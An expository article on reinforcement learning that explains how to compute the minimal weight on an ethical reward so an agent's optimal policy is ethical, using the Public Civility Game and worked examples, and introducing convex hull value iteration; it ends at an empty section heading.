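# Computing a minimal ethical weight through convex hull value iteration

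## Decision problems with two rewards, and a grid example

In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to act in the way that gets it the most numerical reward. Designers who want the agent to respect moral norms often add a second reward, which penalises breaking a norm and gives a bonus for praiseworthy actions. The agent maximises the total, so its behaviour depends on the size of this *ethical reward* relative to the *individual reward* for its task. If the ethical reward is too small, breaking the norm still gives the highest total. If the ethical reward is multiplied by any number above a threshold, called the *minimal ethical weight*, the behaviour with the highest total is also the ethical one. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar showed how to compute such a weight in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical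 Environments*, using convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008.

*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, gives an example in which a piece of garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at somebody else and arrive early, for an individual reward of 10, or take it to a bin and arrive late, for 5. The ethical reward is −1 for throwing it and +1 for using the bin. With a weight w on the ethical reward, the total is 10 − w for throwing and 5 + w for using the bin, so the agent uses the bin when w is greater than 2.5. At w = 3, for example, the totals are 7 and 8. At exactly 2.5, both are 7.5 and the agent is indifferent.

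The figure of 2.5 depends on the units. If the designer had set the task rewards to 100 and 50, the threshold would have been 25. The case is also easy because there are only two courses of action and their total rewards are already known. An agent that crosses a grid one step at a time has far more options. With six possible actions and a hundred situations, there are 6^100 ways to assign one action to each situation, a number with 78 digits. Asking the same question there requires a model of step-by-step choice.

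### One reward: the Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The process is called "Markov" because, once the present state is known, the past makes no difference to what happens next. On a grid, a state can list the position of everything that can move.

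A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its *value* from a state s is the expected sum of the rewards it collects from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

With γ = 0.7, a reward of 20 that arrives after three intervening steps is worth 0.7³ × 20 = 6.86 now. A policy is optimal if, from every state, its value is at least as high as that of any other policy. By a classical theorem, every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, so a designer can, without losing any value, ignore policies that choose actions at random or depend on history.

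*Value iteration* finds the optimal values without going through the policies one by one. It starts from arbitrary guesses, say 0 for every state, and improves them in sweeps. In each sweep every state gets one *Bellman backup*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) ]

For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted current estimate for the next state, and averages this sum over the possible next states. It then keeps the largest of these averages. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ, so they converge to the optimal values.

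A corridor has four cells, with the goal at one end. The goal cell gives a reward of 20 once and ends the episode, every other cell gives −1 for each step the agent spends there, and γ is 0.7. All value estimates start at 0. The first sweep sets the goal to 20 and the other cells to −1. The second gives the cell next to the goal −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The third gives the cell behind it −1 + 0.7 × 13 = 8.1, and the fourth gives the farthest cell −1 + 0.7 × 8.1 = 4.67. A fifth sweep changes nothing, so these are the optimal values, and the optimal policy is to walk toward the goal. An agent that first waited one step in the farthest cell would get −1 + 0.7 × 4.67 = 2.27.

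### Two rewards and one weight

Each step now gives two rewards, an individual reward R0 and an ethical reward Re, which makes the problem a multi-objective MDP. The states, actions, transitions and discount are unchanged, but a policy has a *value vector* (V0, Ve) instead of a single value. Its components are the expected discounted sums of the individual and ethical rewards.

Any two policies can be ranked from a given state when there is one reward, but with two rewards, one policy may have a higher V0 and a lower Ve than the other, and then the values alone don't determine which is better. Value iteration has the same problem, because its backup takes a maximum and pairs of values have no obvious maximum. Each pair therefore has to be turned into one number. Roijers and colleagues call any function that does this a *scalarisation function*. The simplest is a weighted sum, which here gives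 the *scalarised reward* R0 + w·Re, where w is the *ethical weight*.

The weighted sum has a property that makes the whole approach practicable. Expectations and discounted sums both distribute over addition, so

V0 + w·Ve = E[ (R0 + w·Re at the first step) + γ·(R0 + w·Re at the second step) + … ]

Adding up the two rewards separately and then combining the totals gives the same result as combining the rewards at each step and adding up the results. The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary MDP with one reward, which any standard method can solve. Most other scalarisation functions lack this property. Suppose a designer scored a policy by the smaller of its two totals, with no discounting. Rewards of (3, 0) at one step and (0, 3) at the next have totals (3, 3) and a score of 3, but scoring each step separately gives 0 and 0. Roijers and colleagues point out that with such functions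 the optimal policy may need memory or random choices, and that the standard methods no longer apply.

They also normalise the weights to sum to 1, whereas the work on ethical weights fixes the weight of R0 at 1 and lets w vary. Dividing the pair (1, w) by 1 + w converts the second convention to the first without changing the ranking of policies.

Some problems come with natural linear weights. The survey's example is a mine that yields several minerals, where each mineral is an objective and the weights are the day's market prices. Hitting a stranger with garbage has no market price, so the designer of an ethical agent first decides how the agent should behave, then looks for a weight that produces that behaviour. Another approach is to treat ethics as a constraint, so that any policy that violates it ranks below every policy that satisfies it, whatever rewards they earn. A weighted sum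 doesn't guarantee this priority, so the ethical weight has to be large enough for ethics to come first.

### From hand-set bonuses to a computed weight

Ethical rewards of this kind were in use before there was any method for choosing their size. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave their agents an additional reward for moves that a policy derived from human data marked as ethically relevant. The scheme rewards good decisions, punishes bad ones and stays neutral where ethics is not involved. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Yu, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2018), explains that it assumes most observed human behaviour is ethical. In three small simulations, one about fetching milk and two about driving, Wu and Lin's agents made more of the positive ethical decisions, such as saving people, than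 the human policies did, and stayed competitive on the original task. These results are encouraging, but they don't assure a designer that the bonus will be big enough in another environment.

Peter Vamplew, who co-wrote the 2014 survey, and other colleagues had raised the general worry in 2018 that the relative scale of the rewards heavily influences what the agent learns under a linear weighting. This matters most where a norm allows no exceptions. A robot sent to buy an object should never steal it, however much time that would save.

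Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, went further by proving a sufficient condition for two agents that learn side by side. No unethical behaviour survives in equilibrium if the worst outcome for an agent that makes its best ethical response is better than the best outcome for an unethical agent. In their example, an ethical agent paired with an unethical one could expect 4.37 per episode, while an unethical agent paired with an ethical one could expect 6.38. They set both a penalty and a bonus of 10, which reverses that order, and remarked that other values might also work. Rodríguez Soto reprints the details of the example in the thesis.

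A year later the same three authors wrote that they knew of no linear weighting with a theoretical guarantee of ethical learning, and they listed their own 2020 paper among the examples. This is a little harsh, given what that paper proves. But it offers no procedure for finding the numbers, and they concede that checking the condition can take a lot of computation in larger games.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) split the problem in two. *Reward specification* turns ethical knowledge into an ethical reward. *Ethical embedding* combines that reward with the individual one, so that an agent which maximises the combination behaves ethically. The 2021 paper takes the specification as given and solves the embedding, which amounts to choosing w. An ethical reward may describe the wrong behaviour, or it may describe the right behaviour but have too little weight to bring it about. Computing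 w can fix only the second problem.

The ethical reward always has two parts, following a distinction in moral philosophy between what is required and what is merely good to do. The normative part is zero or negative and punishes violations of norms. The evaluative part is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions, including those that nobody could demand. Keeping the parts separate is meant to stop an agent from piling up good deeds while ignoring some of its obligations. An *ethical policy* is defined as one that reaches the best possible total on both parts at once.

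The 2021 paper shows that one weight is enough for both the penalty and praise parts of the ethical reward, provided that an ethical policy exists. (The paper invokes the maxim "ought implies can".) If some policy achieves both the best penalty total and the best praise total, then only such a policy can achieve the best sum, because falling short on either part lowers the sum. A single weight can therefore multiply the sum, and the ethical reward Re can stand for both parts added together. The argument fails if no ethical policy exists. For example, if the only way to earn a bonus of 10 is to incur a penalty of 10, the two cancel out in the sum.

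### The Public Civility Game

The running example in this literature is the Public Civility Game, which the 2020 paper introduced. Two agents, L on the left and R on the right, cross a small grid every day, each towards its own goal. A piece of garbage lies in the way, and there are bins at the side of the path. An agent can move forward, left or right, or push garbage that is in front of it in any of these directions. The agents can never share a cell. A state consists of the positions of L, R and the garbage.

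In the 2021 version, only L learns. R follows a fixed behaviour, and the garbage starts directly in front of L. The individual reward is 20 when L is at its goal and −1 otherwise, which encourages L to reach its goal quickly. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at R, +10 for pushing it into the bin, and 0 for anything else.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues single out three policies. The *unethical* policy immediately throws the garbage out of the way, even if someone is standing there. The *regimented* policy follows the norm but does nothing beyond it. It avoids hitting R, in the 2020 description by waiting until the other agent has moved away before pushing the garbage aside. The *ethical* policy takes the garbage to the bin. They publish the value vectors of all three policies from the starting state, but not the number of steps each policy takes. The step counts below are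 reconstructed from those vectors, using the 2020 paper's discount factor of 0.7.

| Policy | Steps at −1 before the 20 | Individual value V0 | Ethical value Ve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical (throw) | 3 | −2.19 + 0.7³ × 20 = 4.67 | −10 |
| Regimented (wait, push aside) | 4 | −2.533 + 0.7⁴ × 20 = 2.27 | 0 |
| Ethical (bin) | 5 | −2.773 + 0.7⁵ × 20 = 0.59 | 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.40 |

The negative number at the start of each sum is the discounted cost of the steps. For three steps it is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 = −2.19, and each further step subtracts the next power of 0.7. V0 falls with every additional step, so only these step counts give the published figures. The first row is for the four-cell corridor above, and the second is for the same corridor with one wasted step.

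The ethical values also show the timing. The penalty of 10 appears undiscounted, so the throw must be L's first action. The bonus is discounted by 0.7⁴, so the garbage drops into the bin on the fifth action, the last one before L collects its 20. An unobstructed walk in the 2020 grid, where three cells separate an agent from its goal, takes three steps too. Throwing the garbage at R apparently does not delay L at all, which is why it is tempting.

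Without discounting, the three routes would earn 17, 16 and 15, so an agent would lose one point for each extra step it took to behave civilly. The discount factor of 0.7 makes delay reduce the return much more. Waiting lowers the individual value by 2.40, more than half, and going on to the bin lowers it by another 1.68. The policies rank in exactly the opposite order on V0 and Ve. An agent that receives only the individual reward will therefore throw the garbage, and comparing the value vectors gives no grounds for rejecting that policy until someone chooses a weight.

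Adding the two rewards without scaling either one means w = 1. The throw then scores 4.67 − 10 = −5.33, waiting scores 2.27, and the bin scores 0.59 + 2.40 = 2.99, so the agent uses the bin. A weight of 1 is larger than necessary, since the agent uses the bin for any weight above 0.7. The discount factor is also 0.7, but this is a coincidence.

The 2022 journal version, which Rodríguez Soto also reprints, gives different numbers for the same game. Its ethical rewards are −1 and +1 instead of −10 and +10, and R has an even chance of standing still at the start. The throw has the vector (4.67, −0.5), presumably because it hits somebody half of the time. The bin has (0.59, 0.24), with a tenth of its former ethical value. The regimented policy has (1.43, 0.12), the average of waiting and binning, as if L did one or the other depending on what R did. The threshold is 7, ten times as high, although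 the behaviour is not ten times harder to obtain.

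## The ethical-optimal policy and the smallest weight that makes it optimal

The thresholds of 2.5 in the garbage example and 0.7 and 7 in the two versions of the Public Civility Game come from one formula. The formula compares the policy the designer wants with every less ethical policy, so it requires an exact definition of the policy the designer wants.

### Three definitions

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an *ethical policy* as one that, from every state, reaches the best possible totals for both penalties and praise.

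Under this definition, whether a policy is ethical depends on what is possible in its environment. If every route breaks some norm, a policy can still be ethical by incurring the smallest discounted penalty. Because of discounting, timing also matters. In the Public Civility Game, an agent that took two more steps to reach the bin would have an ethical value of 10 × 0.7⁶ = 1.18 instead of 2.40, so its policy would not count as ethical, even though it put the garbage in the same bin.

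An *ethical-optimal policy* has the highest V0 among the ethical policies. If the agent put the garbage in the bin and then wasted one step, it would keep its ethical value of 2.40, but its individual value would fall from 0.59 to −0.59. Its policy would be ethical but not ethical-optimal. An environment can have several ethical-optimal policies, but they all have the same value vector, V* = (V0*, Ve*).

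A single policy can be best from all states at once. To show this, we can delete in each state every action that would bring the ethical value below its maximum. The remaining actions form an MDP with one reward, R0, whose optimal policies are the ethical-optimal policies. This amounts to ranking policies lexicographically, by ethical value first and by individual value only to break ties.

The *ethical embedding problem* is to find a positive weight w such that every optimal policy for the scalarised reward R0 + w·Re is ethical-optimal. A standard MDP algorithm may return any optimal policy, so a weight that makes other policies optimal alongside the ethical-optimal ones doesn't solve the problem. The individual reward also has to keep a positive weight, because under the ethical reward alone all ethical policies would be optimal, including the one that wastes a step after using the bin.

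### The formula for the minimal weight

Take any policy π with a lower ethical value than Ve*, and write its value vector as (V0, Ve). The ethical-optimal policy has the higher scalarised value if

V0* + w·Ve* > V0 + w·Ve

Moving the terms with w to one side gives w·(Ve* − Ve) > V0 − V0*. Since Ve* − Ve is positive, dividing by it doesn't reverse the inequality:

w > (V0 − V0*) / (Ve* − Ve)

The numerator is the individual reward that the agent gains by being less ethical, and the denominator is the ethical value that it gives up. The ratio is therefore a price, in individual reward per unit of ethical value. The ethical-optimal policy has to beat all the less ethical policies, so the weight has to exceed the largest of these ratios:

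w_min = the maximum of (V0 − V0*) / (Ve* − Ve) over all policies with Ve < Ve*, or 0 if no ratio is positive

For the thesis example, the formula gives w_min = (10 − 5) / (1 − (−1)) = 2.5. If w_min is 0, no policy that is less ethical than the ethical-optimal one earns more individual reward, so any positive weight solves the problem. This happens when the path is clear and the agent gains nothing by misbehaving.

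The Public Civility Game has two less ethical policies to compare with the bin.

| Alternative to using the bin | Individual gain | Ethical loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw, rewards of ±10 | 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08 | 2.40 + 10 = 12.40 | 0.33 |
| Wait and push aside, rewards of ±10 | 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 | 2.40 − 0 = 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Throw, rewards of ±1 | 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08 | 0.24 + 0.5 = 0.74 | 5.5 |
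| Regimented, rewards of ±1 | 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 | 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 | 7 |

In both versions, the milder alternative, waiting, sets the threshold. Throwing the garbage at R gains the agent more than twice as much as waiting does, but it loses so much ethical value that a small weight is enough to rule it out. Waiting breaks no norm and only forgoes the bonus. If the designer cared only about R not being hit, the weight would only have to make waiting better than throwing, which takes a weight above (4.67 − 2.27) / 10 = 0.24. Requiring the agent to also do the praiseworthy thing nearly triples the weight needed.

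The definitions apply from every state, so Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, take the maximum over states as well as over policies when they write out this ratio in a proof. For an agent with a fixed starting state, including other states can raise the threshold only through those that the ethical-optimal policy never enters. If that policy reaches a state after k steps with probability p, giving in to a temptation there changes both the individual and the ethical value at the start by p·γᵏ times the change at that state, and this factor cancels in the ratio.

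The same cancellation explains why R's random first move, introduced in the later version of the game, does not change the threshold. With that randomness, the regimented policy differs from the ethical one only half of the time. This halves both its individual gain of 1.68 and its ethical loss, so their ratio stays the same apart from the change of units.

### Why the weight must exceed the threshold

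When w equals a positive w_min, the policy with the largest ratio ties with the ethical-optimal policy. In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, using the bin and waiting both score 2.27 at w = 0.7, so an agent that maximises this total has no reason to prefer the bin. Below 0.7, waiting scores higher. The weights that solve the embedding problem are therefore all those greater than w_min. This set has no smallest member, so the "minimal ethical weight" is its lower bound and does not itself solve the problem.

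Designers therefore add a margin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a weight of 0.71 for the game with rewards of ±10, and the 2022 journal version uses 7.1 for the game with rewards of ±1. They point out that any positive margin changes which policy is optimal. The new optimal policy's lead over its closest rival is the margin multiplied by the rival's ethical loss, which is 0.01 × 2.40 = 0.024 with the weight of 0.71 and 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 with 7.1. The second lead is half a percent of a total of about 2.29.

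### Why a large enough weight exists

A formula with a maximum in it is useful only if the maximum exists and is finite. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some positive weight solves the embedding problem. Their theorem rests on three premises:

1. The MDP has finitely many states and actions.
2. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of R0 + w·Re, so the weighted problem is an ordinary MDP with one reward.
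3. At least one ethical policy exists.

The second premise means that only deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, need to be considered. The first premise makes the number of these policies finite. The third ensures that there is an ethical policy to make optimal.

The 2021 conference paper only sketches the proof, but a workshop paper from the same year, *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021), gives it in full. The proof starts from an arbitrary weight. If an unethical policy is optimal at this weight, its ethical value is below the maximum in at least one state. A large enough increase in the weight makes the policy score worse than an ethical policy in that state, and it still scores worse at any higher weight. One of the unethical policies requires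 the largest increase. Once the weight has risen by that amount, no unethical policy can be optimal, so every optimal deterministic policy is ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, so the optimal ones are those with the highest V0, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

In the Public Civility Game, the agent throws the garbage when w = 0. At w = 0.34, the ethical policy of using the bin scores 1.41 and throwing scores 1.27, but waiting is optimal with 2.27. At w = 0.71, using the bin also scores higher than waiting, so it becomes optimal.

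The workshop paper explicitly justifies the claim that some policy requires the greatest increase by noting that there are finitely many deterministic policies. If there were infinitely many, each might require a finite increase, but the increases might grow without limit.

The 2022 journal version, which Rodríguez Soto reprints in the thesis, reaches the same conclusion by comparing lines. It uses normalised weights, 1 − u for the individual reward and u for the ethical reward, with u between 0 and 1. The lead of the ethical-optimal policy over an unethical one with a higher V0 is then

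f(u) = (1 − u)·(V0* − V0) + u·(Ve* − Ve)

f is negative at u = 0, where only the individual reward counts, and positive at u = 1, where only the ethical reward counts. Since f is a straight line, it crosses zero exactly once. In the garbage example, f(u) = −5·(1 − u) + 2u, which is zero at u = 5/7. Dividing the ethical weight of 5/7 by the individual weight of 2/7 gives 2.5 again.

The proof then selects the unethical policy with the greatest crossing point, and the ethical-optimal policy beats every unethical policy at every u between that point and 1. This step also relies on finiteness, because a finite set of crossing points below 1 has a greatest member, which is also below 1. An infinite set might contain crossing points arbitrarily close to 1, which would leave no solution below 1.

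Both proofs compare only deterministic policies, although an agent could also act at random. In the garbage example, an agent that throws with probability p and otherwise uses the bin gains 5p in individual reward and loses 2p in ethical reward, so the ratio is 2.5 for any p > 0. In general, the value vector of a randomised policy is an average of the value vectors of deterministic policies, so its ratio cannot exceed the largest of their ratios.

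### When no ethical policy exists

The third premise does not hold in every environment. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, with no penalty or bonus, or commit a violation that receives a penalty of −1 and enables a praiseworthy act that receives a bonus of +3. The task reward is the same in both cases. The best possible penalty total is 0 and the best possible bonus total is 3, but no policy achieves both, so this environment has no ethical policy.

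The ethical reward totals 0 for doing nothing and 2 for the violation, so any positive weight makes the agent break the norm. A designer who responded by raising the weight would strengthen the incentive to misbehave. At w = 10, the violation scores 20 more than doing nothing.

The problem arises because a single weight multiplies the sum of penalties and bonuses. Separate weights solve this example if the weight on penalties is more than three times the weight on bonuses. With a penalty weight of 4 and a bonus weight of 1, the violation scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the agent does nothing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues allow separate weights when they state the embedding problem, and merge them only under the assumption that an ethical policy exists.

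Conflicts of this kind don't require contrived numbers. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The robot should not push people off the bridge, and it should rescue people who have fallen into the water. Sometimes it cannot do both, because someone on the bridge is between it and a drowning person. With a penalty for pushing and a bonus for rescuing, no policy is ethical from such a state. Dargasz instead gives the agent explicit moral rules and handles the conflict by giving one obligation priority over the other.

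In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added priorities to the embedding itself. Their designer supplies an ordered list of moral values, each with its own reward. The list includes the individual objective, called "achievement", which may never come first. They redefine an ethical policy as one that is optimal in the lexicographic order given by the list. Every finite environment has such a policy, so their theorem no longer needs to assume that one exists. The proof merges all the rewards below the top one into a single weighted reward, which reduces the problem to two rewards, and then applies the ratio formula.

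A designer who uses this method has to decide in advance which value comes first. The conflict can also reappear inside a single value, because the reward for each value is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. If the violation of −1 and the good act of +3 both concern the same value, their sum is 2, and the policy that breaks the norm is ethical by definition. To prevent this, the designer would have to list respect for the norm as a separate, higher value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) show that an autonomous vehicle's ethical behaviour changes with the order of its values, which are safety, achievement and comfort.

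### When there are infinitely many policies

An agent that chooses from a continuous range of actions has infinitely many deterministic policies, even if there is only one state. Suppose it chooses a number a between 0 and 1, such as how far to exceed a speed limit, with an individual reward of √a and an ethical reward of −a. The ethical-optimal choice is a = 0, which earns 0 for both rewards.

With a weight w, the agent maximises √a − w·a. The derivative, 1/(2√a) − w, is zero at a = 1/(4w²). For w of at least 1/2, this value is within the permitted range and is the best choice. For smaller weights, the agent chooses a = 1. A weight of 1 gives a = 0.25, a weight of 5 gives 0.01, and a weight of 50 gives 0.0001. The violation shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weight solves the embedding problem.

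No finite threshold exists here because choosing a instead of 0 gains the agent √a for a violation of size a. The ratio is therefore 1/√a, which grows without limit as a approaches 0. Restricting the agent to multiples of 0.01 makes the threshold finite, because the smallest possible violation then has a ratio of 1/√0.01 = 10. With multiples of 0.0001, the threshold is 100. Rounding the actions makes the theorem apply, but the resulting weight depends on how finely the designer rounds.

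*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with an uncertain model of the environment, gives the geometric counterpart of this result for Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can beat on one reward without doing worse on another. If the set of achievable value vectors is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. If the set is convex but not a polytope, some weights may have to be zero. Finite MDPs with two rewards produce polytopes, but the speeding example produces a curve that becomes so steep near a = 0 that only a zero weight on the individual reward makes a = 0 optimal.

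A finite number of policies is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. The individual gain per unit of ethical loss only needs to have an upper limit. If the individual reward were a instead of √a, this ratio would be 1 for every violation, and any weight above 1 would bring the agent to a = 0. If the original example instead had an additional penalty of 0.1 for any violation, however small, the ratio would be √a / (a + 0.1). Its largest value is about 1.58, at a = 0.1, so a weight of 1.6 would be enough. Designers can often create such a limit by adding a fixed penalty for even the slightest breach of a norm.

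### The scale of the rewards

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, object to linear weighting because it is sensitive to the relative scale of the rewards. They argue for keeping the rewards separate and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. A designer who sets the ethical weight by hand has no good answer to this objection.

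Computing the weight answers much of the objection. If the designer divides every ethical reward by 10, every ethical loss in the ratio formula is also divided by 10, so w_min becomes 10 times as large. The product w·Re and the behaviour stay the same. The workshop paper on the Public Civility Game confirms this. It has the same random first move for R as the 2022 journal version, but its rewards are ±10 and its threshold is 0.7 instead of 7.

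w_min is therefore meaningful only relative to the units of the rewards, and a weight computed for one version of a game can't be reused in a version with different units. The 2022 journal version makes this mistake. It derives a weight of 7.1 for rewards of ±1, but then describes an agent that learns from R0 + 0.71·Re. With rewards of ±1 and a weight of 0.71, throwing the garbage would score about 4.3 and using the bin about 0.8, so an agent that learned correctly would throw it. The agent in the experiment learned to use the bin, and its ethical value settled at 2.4, so the run presumably used the old rewards of ±10.

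Uniform rescaling is harmless, but changing the rewards relative to each other can change the threshold. If the designer of the Public Civility Game reduced the penalty for hitting R from 10 to 1 and left the bonus at 10, the ethical-optimal policy would be the same, but the ratio for throwing would rise to 4.08 / (2.40 + 1) = 1.2. This exceeds the 0.7 for waiting, so throwing would now determine the threshold, which would be 1.2. The designer can find the new threshold by repeating the computation after the change.

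The objection applies again when the environment changes after the designer has fixed the weight. If the reward for reaching the goal rose from 20 to 40 in the game with rewards of ±10, the three routes would have individual values of 11.53 for throwing, 7.07 for waiting and 3.95 for the bin. The threshold would rise to about 1.3. An agent still using the weight of 0.71 would score 4.43 for throwing, 7.07 for waiting and 5.65 for the bin. It would therefore wait, obeying the norm but leaving the garbage lying about. A rule that always puts ethics first would avoid this problem, because no change in the individual reward could outweigh an ethical difference.

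### Why look for the smallest weight

All weights above w_min have the same optimal policies, but choosing a very large weight without calculating w_min is risky because the weight may still be too small. Suppose that a praiseworthy act immediately reduces the agent's reward by 1 and earns a bonus of 10 thirty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.7, the bonus is worth 10 × 0.7³⁰, or about 0.000225, when the agent decides. The minimal weight w_min is therefore about 4,440, and a weight of 1,000 would be too small.

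This is a reason to know the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the designer should stay close to it. The reason given in the 2022 journal version is that the new environment should resemble the original one, in which the agent cared only about its individual objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues similarly want a weight that interferes as little as possible with the agent's learning. The optimal behaviour is identical for all sufficient weights, so the resemblance lies in how much the task still counts in the total. In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, wasting a step after using the bin lowers the agent's individual value by 1.18. At a weight of 0.71 the best total is 2.29, so this loss is about half of it. At a weight of 100 the best total is about 241, and the loss is half a percent of it.

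Another reason to keep the weights small is to limit the reward the designer must supply. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assumed that the designer supplies the ethical rewards and looked for the weights that give the agent the smallest total. In their example with four actions and three values, weights of 10, 1 and 100 make the ethical action best with a total of 843, and weights of 3, 1 and 4 also make it best with a total of 47. Even these smaller weights are larger than necessary, since equal weights of 1 give the ethical action 15 and the others 10, 8 and 7.

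For a program that learns in simulation, rewards are only numbers, and a large one is as easy to give as a small one. The cost of rewards matters if the agent belongs to somebody else and responds to real incentives. Rodríguez Soto considers this case and compares the method to mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets up rules and payments so that self-interested participants bring about a desired result. He argues that the designer of the environment may be unable to control the preferences or the learning algorithm of a third party's agent. However, computing w_min requires the agent's individual reward, so the designer must still know these preferences. The cost argument also applies mainly to bonuses. An agent that breaks no norm incurs no penalty, so a large weight on penalties alone would not change what the designer pays a well-behaved agent.

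Ease of learning is the most practical consideration, and it doesn't favour the very smallest weight. An agent that learns from limited experience makes errors in its value estimates. With a huge weight, these errors may hide the differences in task performance, which are tiny compared with the ethical rewards. With a weight barely above w_min, they may instead hide the advantage of using the bin over waiting, which is only 0.024 at w = 0.71.

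## Convex hull value iteration, step by step

The formula for w_min compares the ethical-optimal policy with every less ethical one, and even a small grid has far too many policies to list. Most of them can be ignored because no positive weight makes them optimal. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) presents convex hull value iteration (CHVI), an algorithm that finds the value vectors of the remaining policies. It works like ordinary value iteration, but stores a set of value vectors for each state and action instead of one number.

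CHVI is a planning method, despite the word "learning" in the paper's title. It needs the transition probabilities and rewards from the start and does not learn by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) says that other papers often get this wrong. In ethical embedding, the designer runs CHVI on a model of the environment before the agent learns anything.

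### The convex hull and the Pareto front

Barrett and Narayanan introduce the idea with a guinea pig that runs through a maze and can eat only one of four stashes of food per run. The rewards, written as (hay, carrot), are (1, 0) at location 1, (0, 1) at location 2, (0.6, 0.6) at location 3 and (0.7, 0.4) at location 4.

Suppose an animal gives hay a weight of u and carrot a weight of 1 − u. Its score is then u at location 1, 1 − u at location 2, 0.6 at location 3 and 0.4 + 0.3u at location 4. Location 1 is best when u is above 0.6, location 2 when u is below 0.4, and location 3 in between. Location 4 is never best, because it beats location 3 only when u is above 2/3 and location 1 only when u is below 4/7, and no u satisfies both. It comes closest at u = 0.6, where its score is 0.58 and locations 1 and 3 both score 0.6.

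In this literature, the *convex hull* is the set of value vectors that are best for at least one positive weighting of the rewards. In the maze, it consists of locations 1, 2 and 3.

Geometers use the term differently, to mean the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A rubber band stretched around pins on a board takes the shape of their convex hull. The four stashes give the same corners under both definitions, but an empty fifth location at (0, 0) would be a corner only under the geometric one, because no animal that likes either food would go there. Roijers and colleagues point out that multi-objective research keeps only the part of the geometric hull that is best for some weight. Barrett and Narayanan start from the geometric definition and narrow it to the boundary points that are maximal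 in some direction, which still allows directions with negative weights.

The *Pareto front* is a third set, and it is often larger than the convex hull. It contains every vector that no other vector *dominates*, where one vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Every vector on the convex hull is also on the Pareto front, because a dominated vector scores lower than the vector that dominates it at any positive weighting. The converse is false. Location 4 is on the Pareto front, since it has more hay than locations 2 and 3 and more carrot than location 1, but it is not on the convex hull.

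The difference between the two sets disappears if the agent may randomise its choices. A guinea pig that visits location 3 three times out of four and location 1 otherwise gets (0.7, 0.45) on average, which is as much hay as location 4 offers and more carrot. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) states the general rule that the Pareto front and the convex hull coincide when randomised policies are included.

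Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the fact behind this rule, which is that in a finite MDP the value vectors of all policies that depend only on the current state, including randomised ones, form a convex set. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregular. A convex set has no dents, so a straight line can touch any point on its upper-right edge with the whole set on one side. The line's tilt gives the weights for which that point is best. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same geometric fact to answer questions about systems with several rewards.

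Randomised policies are not needed to maximise a weighted sum, however. A guinea pig that splits its visits evenly between locations 1 and 3 averages (0.8, 0.3), which scores 0.6 at u = 0.6, the same as either location alone. At any other u it scores less than one of them. Roijers and colleagues count such a policy as part of the convex hull because it is optimal for some weight, and they call a smaller collection that still contains a best policy for every weight a *convex coverage set*. Storing the corners of the hull is enough, and a deterministic policy achieves each corner. Lu and colleagues add that a corner is the optimum for almost every weight, and that even the slightest change to one of the exceptional weights makes a corner the optimum again.

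### Sets in place of numbers

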